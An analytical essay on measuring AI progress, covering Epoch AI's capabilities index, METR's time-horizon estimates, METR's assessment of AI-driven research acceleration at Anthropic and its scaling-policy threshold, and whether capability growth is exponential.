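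Progress sped up on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. On these three, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. The reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single straight line for all models gave the best forecasts.

But several accelerating curves did almost as well as the reasoning split. Epoch AI dropped small parts of the data in turn and counted a curve among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Several curves met this standard on each of the three measures. The study therefore supports a speed-up but doesn't establish the new speed, or whether the speed changed once or is still rising. Suppose growth rose from 8 points a year in early 2023 to 15 in early 2025. If the speed changed only once, growth would still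 be 15 points a year in early 2027, but on a quadratic curve it would be 22.

Testing on later data also can't remove hindsight from the choice of curves. It keeps overfitting to old scores from making a curve look best, but Epoch AI chose its list of curves in 2026, already knowing that reasoning models had arrived in September 2024. A forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reason to propose a split at that September.

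Newer models offer a fairer test. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the ECI frontier had risen in a straight line at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. It rose 13.4 points in the eleven months from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 12.5 points in the ten months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026), or about 15 points a year in both periods. The faster pace thus held steady up to that summer, which counts against the steeper curves. Claude Fable 5.2's record score of 174 in November is at the upper edge of the range that the line predicted, but the comparison is rough because Epoch AI changed its statistical method that month.

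### A lasting change from reasoning models

The simplest explanation is that reasoning models gave companies a new way to make progress. Companies had mostly improved models by pretraining them on more text with more compute. Now they could also expand reinforcement learning and let models think for longer. In Ho and colleagues' data, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. A forecast made just before then would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. If the new methods keep working, there is no reason to expect progress to slow again.

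The April date is about what we should expect if the real change came in September 2024, when o1-preview and o1-mini came out. September is after the whole 90% range for the date of the bend, but Epoch AI's first analysis forced its two lines to meet. If models jump to a higher level and then improve faster, lines that have to meet will do so before the jump. The separate lines from September 2026 fit this pattern. On the day o1-mini came out, the line for other models stood at about 132.6 and the line for reasoning models at 137.3. Extended backwards, they cross in February 2024.

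A more serious problem is that the growth rate for non-reasoning models depends heavily on GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that these models improved by 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. GPT-4 scored 126.2, and the next model to set a record, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5 almost a year later. A line fitted to the nine record-setters from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5 rises by about 11 points a year. If GPT-4 is left out, reasoning models therefore improved about 1.3 times as fast as non-reasoning models, rather than 2.2 times as fast.

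GPT-4 belongs in the history, but its score is uncertain, with a 90% range from 121 to 130, and a comparison shouldn't depend so heavily on one data point. METR's time horizons have a similar flat stretch, with 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 3.6 minutes for the November version. Part of the apparent speed-up in 2024 may be the end of a lull in which other companies were catching up with OpenAI. Reasoning models explain the jump in capability better than they explain the whole change in the rate of progress.

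The labels also make the comparison less clear, because Epoch AI, for simplicity, counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. From March 2025, the split therefore reflects release date as much as method.

### A temporary gain from cheap reinforcement learning

Another possibility is that companies found a method that took little compute to expand at first but will soon take a lot. Ord makes this case in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* using benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models. A company can raise a model's score by using more compute for reinforcement learning during training or for thinking when the model answers. Ord estimates that matching the gain from 100 times as much compute for thinking takes 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning.

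Such increases were possible because companies had hardly used reinforcement learning before. If a company spends 100 units on pretraining and 0.01 on reinforcement learning, a thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning brings that part to 10 units and raises the total cost by only 10%. Another thousandfold increase would bring it to 10,000 units and make the total about 92 times as large. If the second increase adds no more capability than the first, nobody will pay for it. Ord concludes that most further gains from this approach will have to come from longer reasoning, which customers pay for every time they use the model.

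On this account, the ECI should return to roughly its earlier rate of growth once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training budgets, but scores would remain higher than if growth had never sped up. Two years at 15 points a year instead of 8 would leave models 14 points ahead, which is nearly two years of progress at the old rate.

Inference costs have been falling quickly, which weakens the part of the argument about long reasoning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* compares two models that each solved about 27% of the problems on FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the total cost. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. Ord's point about training still stands, because cheaper answers don't make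 the next thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning affordable.

The better evidence against a temporary boost is that the line stayed straight until the summer of 2026, almost two years after o1. That rules out a very brief boost but not one that fades more slowly, because outsiders don't know how much companies now spend on reinforcement learning or how close it is to making up most of the training cost.

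### A change in the tests

The apparent speed-up in both measures could also be due to changes in the tests. Newer benchmarks tend to have higher discrimination, meaning that scores rise more steeply with capability. In the ECI, benchmarks from 2024 or later are on average about one and a half times as steep as older ones.

Suppose capability grows by one unit every year. The log-odds of a right answer then rise by 1 a year on older benchmarks with a slope of 1, and by 1.5 a year on newer benchmarks with a slope of 1.5. Dividing each rise by the correct slope recovers the steady growth. But if the calculation estimates the newer slope as 1.2, it will convert a gain of 1.5 in log-odds into 1.25 units of capability, and progress will seem to have sped up by a quarter. Such an error is quite possible, because the fitting procedure penalises large parameter values and assumes that every benchmark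 has a curve of the same shape. The shift towards mathematics and programming benchmarks, which suit reasoning models, would add to the effect.

METR's tasks also come from different collections, one for tasks shorter than a minute and another for most of the longer ones. Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in success rates between the two. A long task is a chain of short steps, so a small improvement on each step can greatly increase the chance of completing the whole task. The longer tasks should therefore separate models more sharply, and a steady rise in ability could make the horizon grow faster as models move on to them. If so, the agreement between METR's measure and the ECI would come from a shared flaw, so neither would confirm the other.

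WeirdML fits this account well. It is a single benchmark with a fairly gentle slope, so it has no join, and it shows no speed-up. Epoch AI offers other explanations. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies haven't directed their reinforcement learning at that kind of work. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a modest change.

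This explanation doesn't fit the dates well for the time horizon. GPT-4's horizon was already several minutes in March 2023, so the best models had moved past the shortest tasks a year and a half before the bend that Epoch AI places in October 2024. Failures on short tasks still affect the fitted curve for later models, but the join alone can't easily explain a change so long afterwards. For the ECI, the new benchmarks and the new models arrived at about the same time, so this explanation probably accounts for some of the apparent speed-up. It could account for all of it only if the errors in the slopes were large and nearly all in the same direction.

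The speed-up might be narrow even if it was measured perfectly. The three measures that accelerated lean towards programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and companies have trained hardest. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argues that progress in the areas people measure is continuing at its usual pace, and that companies pay for training data that looks nearly identical to the tests. If so, rising scores reflect where companies spent their money. That would explain why scores rose faster than before only if spending on such data also grew, but it is a good reason not to extend the 2024 figures to work that can't be graded automatically.

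### What would tell the explanations apart

The most useful evidence would come from one private test with a very wide range of difficulty, given under the same conditions to models from every year since 2023. Its tasks would stay the same, so an acceleration in the results couldn't come from replacing old tests with new ones. If the ECI showed an acceleration in 2024 and this test didn't, the change of benchmarks would be the most likely cause of the ECI's acceleration. Half of the tasks could require human grading. An acceleration only in the automatically graded half would suggest that reinforcement learning on checkable problems was the cause. Such a test gets harder to run every year because companies withdraw old models. Partly for that reason, METR could retest only 14 of its 33 models in January 2026.

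Researchers could also learn from existing data. They could recalculate the ECI with a fixed balance of subjects, or refit it under different assumptions about the slopes, and see how much of the bend remains. They could also compare models that use the same number of reasoning tokens. If progress did not speed up at a fixed number of tokens, then the extra speed came from letting models think for longer, and it will last only as long as customers will pay for more thinking.

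Outsiders would need to know what share of their compute companies use for reinforcement learning to judge whether the faster pace can continue. If that share has already stopped growing and the ECI is still rising at 14 points a year, Ord's explanation is doubtful. If the share is still growing steeply from a low base, we can't infer much from the straight line since 2024 about what will happen once that growth stops.

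## Has progress at Anthropic doubled in speed since late 2025?

In August 2026 Anthropic gave METR access to some of its most sensitive records, including benchmark scores for unreleased models and the compute it had used in training. METR wanted to find out whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much AI had contributed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the pace had probably doubled on well-specified tasks, those with a clear goal and a gradable result.

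METR's work took eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it had to rely on the scores in Anthropic's records.

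### Where the factor of two comes from

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes a similar comparison from METR, that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025.

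| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Changing that assumption gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

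Suppose a model answers every question below its level of ability and fails the rest. Its score is the share of questions below that level, so the link between score and ability depends on how the designer spread the difficulties. If they are spread evenly, going from 95% to 97.5% takes as much added ability as going from 50% to 52.5%. If they follow a bell curve, it takes five times as much, and on the logistic curve that the ECI uses, about seven times. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so the choice of distribution affects its newest models most. Brinsa reports that most of METR's alternatives fit the data about equally well, so we can't tell from the scores which one is right.

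The speed-up falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Its rivals' scores would then be inflated, and because rivals led for part of the earlier period, the inflation would hide some of the later gain. A private test that no company could prepare for would help distinguish the two explanations, since tuned models should do worse on it than their index scores predict.

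METR's overall judgment also draws on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so it isn't just the 1.9 rounded up. The team was not unanimous, but it doesn't seem to have expected a large number at the start. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that METR's Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

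### What unreleased models add

Anthropic never released four of the models in METR's appendix. According to 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic finished training one in 2022 and the others, called Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October 2026. Model 4 scored 178.6 on the AECI, compared with 174.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 172.5 for Claude Mythos 5.1.

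The three recent models help distinguish a faster pace from a single leap. A company that normally gains 12 points a year might gain an extra 10 from one unusually large step. Its score would rise 22 points that year, 1.8 times the normal amount, and then go back to rising 12 points a year. Mowshowitz thinks that with public models alone, a single jump when the Mythos models arrived and an unchanged pace otherwise could still explain Anthropic's record. Models 2 to 4 came after that jump, and the scores kept climbing. Including the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. That makes a lasting change more likely, but a few months of extra data can't rule out a second jump.

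Researchers also need to date these models the same way as the others. Suppose capability rises 12 points a year and staff get each model six months before the public. A chart that dates public models by release and the newest internal model by its first use will show the internal one 6 points above the trend line, even though progress hasn't sped up. METR could avoid this error because it had the dates when most Anthropic employees got access to models.

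AECI scores from different months may not be comparable, because refitting an index on new benchmarks can shift every score at once. 新智元's *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026), from August, repeats a social-media user's figures of 158.91 for Mythos Preview, 161.29 for Mythos 5 and 162.79 for Model 2. Nobody has shown that these figures are on the same scale as the November scores, so the difference between the two sets may not reflect progress alone.

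In December, Anthropic's Kaplan published charts that extend the record to include internal models from August, September and November. 机器之心 reports that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

### The picture from public models

Anyone can repeat a rough version of METR's calculation with the public ECI. Epoch AI scored Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, at 126.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, at 146.4, a rise of 12.6 points a year. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scored about 162.5, which is 12.5 points above GPT-5. Anthropic's best public score therefore rose by about 21.5 points a year after Sonnet 4.5, roughly 1.7 times as fast as before.

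That ratio depends heavily on Sonnet 4.5's score, which has a range of 143.1 to 148.9. A score at the top of the range makes the earlier rise steeper and the later one shallower, which lowers the speed-up to 1.3. A score at the bottom raises it to 2.5.

The best public models from all companies combined show no speed-up over the same period. Their scores rose by about 15 points a year both before and after GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 scored almost 4 points below GPT-5, so part of Anthropic's later gain was catching up. By November 2026 the trend across all companies had moved somewhat closer to METR's. Fable 5.2 scored 174, which is 24 points above GPT-5 after fifteen months. That is about 19 points a year, or 1.3 times the pace before GPT-5, but the comparison is rough because Epoch AI changed its statistical method.

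A combined trend can also speed up when no individual company does. Todd describes this effect in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth rate rose as Anthropic became a larger share of the total. Similarly, if a company that improves by 20 points a year overtakes one that improves by 12, the pace of the capability frontier jumps from 12 to 20 points a year.

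METR's time-horizon estimates give little support to a doubling in the speed of progress. In January, METR estimated that the time horizon doubled every 4.3 months for models since 2023 and every 2.9 months for models since 2024. News coverage of the November update by Kinniment and colleagues gave a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is between those two estimates, though the tasks have changed. Earlier in 2026, Todd found Claude Opus 4.6 slightly above the time-horizon trend at 50% success but roughly on it at 80%, and Claude Opus 4.7 was on the old trend. So until the Mythos models arrived, someone who followed only public releases had little reason to think that progress had sped up again.

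### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

A faster pace could come from more staff, more compute or better ideas, as well as from AI's help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled and this estimate is right, Anthropic would still be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

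METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Its timing is therefore poor evidence that AI caused it, and the argument that AI did depends on what has kept the pace high since then.

In interviews with METR, Anthropic staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed to any speedup. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

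AI also doesn't yet do this research alone. In August, Model 2 scored 62.8% on CoBench, a set of real research tasks from inside Anthropic, while the company's researchers succeeded on 85%. METR reports that AI can't yet do much on its own in the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much more researchers would have to get done with AI's help to double the pace of progress. Progress comes from both compute and better algorithms. If compute supplied 40% of the old progress and algorithms 60%, then doubling the total without faster growth in compute requires algorithms to supply 160% of the old total, so they must improve 2.7 times as fast. But researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple formula, labour and experimental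 compute matter equally, so algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour. Researchers would then need to get about seven times as much done (2.7² ≈ 7).

Cotra's own range is four to nine times, and perhaps ten by now, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Informal polls of Anthropic staff gave an average of about twelve, but METR treats them as very loose evidence. Kwa's best guess for individual researchers, based on code from the second quarter of 2026, was only 2.5. If that figure still holds, AI can't account for most of a doubling under Cotra's formula. Either AI's help has grown a lot since the spring, or the formula overstates the labour needed, or METR's 80% is too high.

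### What outsiders can check

The public can't read METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

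This is a reasonable concern, since describing what sped up Anthropic's research could help a rival do the same. But the public then has to rely on METR's judgment. METR says that even with full access, much of what it saw had several plausible readings, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine them. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. His agreement is some evidence for them, but he isn't independent of Anthropic.

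Outsiders can compare METR's account with public scores, as above, and see how much the estimate changes with the choice of models and dates. They can't rerun Anthropic's private benchmarks or check the inference from faster progress to its cause. They also don't know how Anthropic divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, because the company dropped that part of the review before METR reached a conclusion.

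METR disclosed possible conflicts of interest too. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Anthropic has proposed to publish more. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. If several groups with that access estimated the speed-up separately, readers would know whether the answer depended on METR's methods, even if all the underlying data stayed secret.

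### A threshold at twice the old speed

Whether the true figure is 1.4 or 2 matters because Anthropic's scaling policy, which links its safety measures to what its models can do, sets a threshold at a doubling. According to Cotra's summary of the version that took effect in July 2026, the threshold is reached only if Anthropic observes or expects overall capability to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. The increase must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating that research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

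In its securities filing of early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. The threshold's wording favours that conclusion, because an expected doubling is enough and AI only has to be a plausible cause.

The choice of baseline makes the case less clear. METR compared the latest year with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace, which must be at least as high as the average. The table uses public ECI scores to show how much this could matter, comparing Anthropic's 21.5 points a year from September 2025 to June 2026 with three earlier periods.

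| Baseline | Models compared | Points a year | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 to September 2025 | Claude 3 Opus and Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6 | 1.7 |
| June 2024 to February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet | 17.4 | 1.2 |
| February to September 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4.5 | 8.2 | 2.6 |

These rates are rough, because an error of 3 points in one score changes a seven-month rate by about 5 points a year. Still, Anthropic would easily pass the threshold if the baseline is the slow months of 2025, but miss it by a wide margin if the baseline is the eight months before them. The answer depends largely on whether eight months counts as "sustained". METR lists an unusually slow baseline among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

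The answer also depends on the length of the recent period. A company might improve by 12 points a year until October 2025, then at an annual rate of 18 points for six months and 30 for the next six. Its average rate over the latest year would be 24 points, double the old rate. Over the latest six months it would be 2.5 times the old rate, and over the latest two years only 1.5 times. Using a shorter period makes it possible to detect a speed-up sooner, but also leads to more false alarms.

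Other developers have chosen different baselines. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of its first threshold for AI-accelerated research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set a much higher bar for its "critical" level. One way to reach it was to produce a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI's lower level depended on whether a model helped every researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would, and involved no rate of progress.

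Anthropic's recent pace on the public ECI is about 2.6 times the frontier's pace before April 2024, which was 8.3 points a year, so it would probably meet the speed condition in Google DeepMind's example. It is far below another developer's warning threshold of five times the baseline, whichever baseline in the table is used.

In Anthropic's August risk report, which covered its models up to 15 July, the estimated speed-up was close enough to two that a small difference could determine whether it counted as a doubling. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic judged in the public version that AI research was significantly faster than it would be without AI, but not yet twice as fast. It was less confident in this assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added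 that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version.

A speed-up relative to research without AI is also different from a speed-up relative to the past. If ideas had become harder to find, and progress without AI would have slowed to 0.8 times its old rate, AI that doubled the pace would bring it to only 1.6 times the old rate. With enough hiring, total progress could more than double in speed even if AI's own contribution were less than twofold.

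METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold. Chan and Huamani quote METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's May review (2026) had found that the February risk report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before being able to automate all of it.

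METR's review of the August report came out on 5 November, almost four months after the date that report covered. In the meantime, Anthropic trained Models 3 and 4. If its pace had doubled, those months brought more than seven months of progress at the old rate.

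## Is AI progress exponential?

Epoch AI's index (the ECI) and METR's time horizon seem to show opposite things about the same models. The best ECI score climbs in a straight line, with perhaps one bend. METR's line is almost flat for years and then rises steeply, if the vertical axis shows ordinary hours. Someone who sees only one of these charts will think that progress is steady if it is the ECI chart, or explosive if it is METR's.

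In fact the two measures largely agree. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that converts a model's capability on their scale, *C*, into a time horizon in minutes:

horizon = exp(3.69*C* − 4.58)

The table compares its results with METR's estimates of January 2026.

| Model | Capability | Horizon from the formula | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 3.8 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
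| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 1 hour |
| o3 | 2.51 | 1.8 hours | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 3 hours | 3.6 hours |

Because *C* is in the exponent, adding a fixed amount to capability multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. An extra 0.19 units, or about 4.5 points on the ECI, doubles the horizon. Frontier models improved by 0.55 units a year, which multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, each year. At that rate, the horizon doubles about every four months.

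Both measures also show progress speeding up in 2024. Ho and colleagues found growth of 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 after. The formula converts these rates into doubling times of 6.4 and 3.3 months, close to METR's figures of seven months over the long run and three months for models since 2024.

People can therefore accept all of these measurements and still disagree about whether progress is exponential, because they disagree about which unit to use. Going from a four-hour horizon to an eight-hour one is the same amount of progress on the ECI as going from four minutes to eight, but sixty times as much when measured in hours. "Exponential" in its ordinary sense requires a scale with a true zero, which hours have and the ECI lacks, but that is a reason to use hours only if they measure capability.

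### The case for hours

Employers and customers pay for work by the hour. A model that can take over eight-hour tasks saves twice as much paid time per task as one limited to four-hour tasks, whatever the difference in ability. An hour also stays the same length from year to year, whereas an ECI point depends on a set of benchmarks and an assumed curve.

METR's method doesn't guarantee an exponential trend, because its calculation never uses release dates. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the growth it shows. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, reports that METR has found exponential patterns in mathematics, science, computer use and autonomous driving as well as in software.

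The explainer advises policymakers to watch the slope of the curve more than its current level. Suppose models' horizons on real work are always a tenth of METR's figures. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so at four months per doubling, every milestone would arrive 13 months later than on the chart. Growth would be just as fast. The same reasoning applies to a stricter standard of success, or to a comparison with experts instead of contractors, as long as the change scales all horizons by the same factor.

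*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap between METR's time horizons and those measured inside AI companies is not constant. It uses ECI scores to extrapolate METR's horizons at 80% success and compares them with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the factor of 33 were constant, OpenAI's internal horizons would trail the extrapolated ones by about 20 months. But from June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one, so the gap was widening.

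This challenge is serious because it concerns the slope, which defenders of the chart consider its most reliable part. But four months is a short record, and the extrapolated figures go far beyond the data. Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to models with horizons of at most a few hours at 50% success, whereas Naam estimates that the best model of September has a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success.

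Some real tasks may also be impossible, an objection that Naam lists among the responses to the article. If 15% of a company's internal tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as missing data, a model must succeed on 94% of the rest to succeed on 80% overall. If the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, these impossible tasks alone make the 80% horizon about five times shorter. They could explain part of the gap, but they would explain its widening only if they had become more common or if the success curve had changed shape.

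### The case against hours

A test might have ten tasks at each of twelve lengths, doubling from one minute to 34 hours. A model that passes every task up to four minutes, and none longer, has a four-minute horizon and gets 30 right. Passing the ten tasks at the next length doubles its horizon. If the best model gains 30 right answers a year, its score rises in a straight line while its horizon grows eightfold every year.

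METR's real tasks behave much like this. The logarithm of the horizon rises almost linearly with the share of tasks a model passes, and the horizon doubles with roughly every six percentage points. Critics can therefore describe the exponential as steady growth in the number of tasks passed, converted into hours.

Defenders can reply that the tasks really do take people that long, and that the results could have been different. Models might not have gained a similar number of right answers each year, and hour-long tasks might not have been harder for AI than minute-long ones. This reply is sound, but it only shows that the length of tasks that AI can do has grown exponentially. It doesn't show whether ability has grown in proportion to that length.

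Human working times suggest that AI ability hasn't grown exponentially. A fluent reader of French can read a page in two minutes. Someone who studied French at school might need an hour with a dictionary, and someone who never learned it several days with a grammar book. These times differ by a factor of hundreds or more, but few people would put the difference in general ability that high. Psychologists who study how long people take over test questions often work with the logarithm of the time, because differences in ability and difficulty tend to multiply the time. Similarly, in METR's data, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

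The time a task takes may grow exponentially with its difficulty because hard tasks are made of easier ones. If each task consists of three tasks from the level below, every step up in difficulty triples the time. A model that masters one more level each year then triples its time horizon every year. Its progress can correctly be described as linear in difficulty level or exponential in time horizon.

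Treating hours as a direct measure of capability also has an odd consequence. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at 719 minutes. If capability is proportional to hours, that gain of 426 minutes was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The figure for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, but a better estimate wouldn't remove the problem, because each time the horizon doubles, it adds as much as all the progress before it.

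The same is true of computer chips, and people accept it there. When the number of transistors on a chip doubles, engineers have added as many as the previous chip had. Moore's law is the observation that this number doubles about every two years. But Nguyen and Fithian note that Moore's law tracks a physical quantity, while the time horizon is a statistical estimate. Even with a perfect estimate, models that can do tasks twice as long aren't necessarily twice as capable, just as a computer with twice as many transistors isn't necessarily twice as useful.

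Usefulness could still grow exponentially, but more slowly than the horizon. Suppose each doubling of the horizon makes an engineer 1.2 times as productive. Ten doublings would multiply the horizon by 1,024 and productivity by about 6.2. If the horizon doubled every four months, productivity would double about every 15 months.

Hours may also stop being a meaningful measure for very long tasks. Cotra notes that debugging one failing test is almost impossible to divide among several people, whereas a month-long project splits into parts fairly well and most year-long projects have to be divided. If a year of work is mostly a collection of tasks that each take a few weeks, a model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size. Its time horizon could jump from weeks to years after only a small gain in ability. Cotra doubts that this will fully work,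 because dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months. But the possibility means that a sudden upward turn in the time horizon wouldn't necessarily show that AI was improving faster.

Hours are therefore useful for planning which jobs to hand over to AI, but they are a poor measure of how much better the newest model is. Counting doublings probably measures improvement more accurately, although not every doubling takes the same amount of improvement. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty rises little from 2 to 30 minutes, so the nearly four doublings in that range took much less improvement than four doublings elsewhere.

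### Three curves that start out alike

Even when measured in hours, the data may not follow an exponential for long. Growth that is slowing towards a ceiling and growth that is speeding up can both look exponential at first. In the table, three imaginary series start at a horizon of one hour and roughly double in the first period. The first follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 200 hours. The second keeps doubling at the same rate. In the third, each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before.

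| Periods since the start | S-curve | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9 hours | 4 hours | 4.2 hours |
| 4 | 15 hours | 16 hours | 20 hours |
| 6 | 49 hours | 64 hours | 124 hours |
| 8 | 113 hours | 256 hours | 995 hours |
| 10 | 167 hours | 1,024 hours | 11,700 hours |

After four periods the horizons are 15, 16 and 20 hours. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5 ran from 2 to 8 hours, so measurements of that quality would be too imprecise to distinguish the three. After eight periods the highest is almost nine times the lowest. The early data also contain little information about the S-curve's ceiling, because raising it from 200 hours to 2,000 would only change the four-period horizon from 14.9 hours to 15.9. The third series reaches infinity after twenty periods, which no real quantity can do, so its formula has to fail before then.

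Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models up to November 2025. Growth on the fitted curve began to slow on 6 June 2025. An S-curve of this kind begins to slow at half its ceiling, and the best models of June 2025 had horizons of about two hours, so the fit implied a ceiling of about four hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, released four days before the paper's date of 9 February 2026, was about 12 hours, roughly three times that ceiling.

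The low ceiling is partly due to how Ge and colleagues fitted their curve. They minimised the squared error in minutes, while METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. If a curve gives 8 minutes for a model whose horizon is 4, it is wrong by a factor of two, but the squared error is only 16. A 10% error on a horizon of 160 minutes gives a squared error of 256. The fit therefore depended almost entirely on the last few models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with METR's curve isn't fair, because the two methods minimise different errors. They say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, not to offer a rigorous one of their own.

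They also proposed a model in which the horizon is the product of two S-curves, one for basic language ability and one for reasoning. When the first levels off, growth in the second can keep the horizon growing roughly exponentially until the second slows too. In their fit, basic ability began to slow in November 2024 and reasoning would begin to slow in June 2026. The model's forecasts stayed close to those of METR's exponential until about July 2026, then flattened while METR's kept climbing.

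The evidence since then favours the exponential. Newsroom America reports that the trend continued on checkable tasks in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. But the general argument for S-curves still holds. If the trend depends on a new breakthrough whenever an old method reaches its limits, it will last only as long as the breakthroughs keep coming, and a curve fitted to the past can't show when they will stop.

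Growth could be faster than exponential if AI speeds up its own development. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes a loop in which AI with a higher ECI provides more research labour, which increases the total research effort and raises the ECI further. Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Suppose a company takes a year to gain 15 points and then has 1.5 times as much research effort. The next 15 points will take about ten months if they need 1.3 times as much work, but almost 14 months if they need 1.7 times as much, in which case progress will slow down despite the help from AI.

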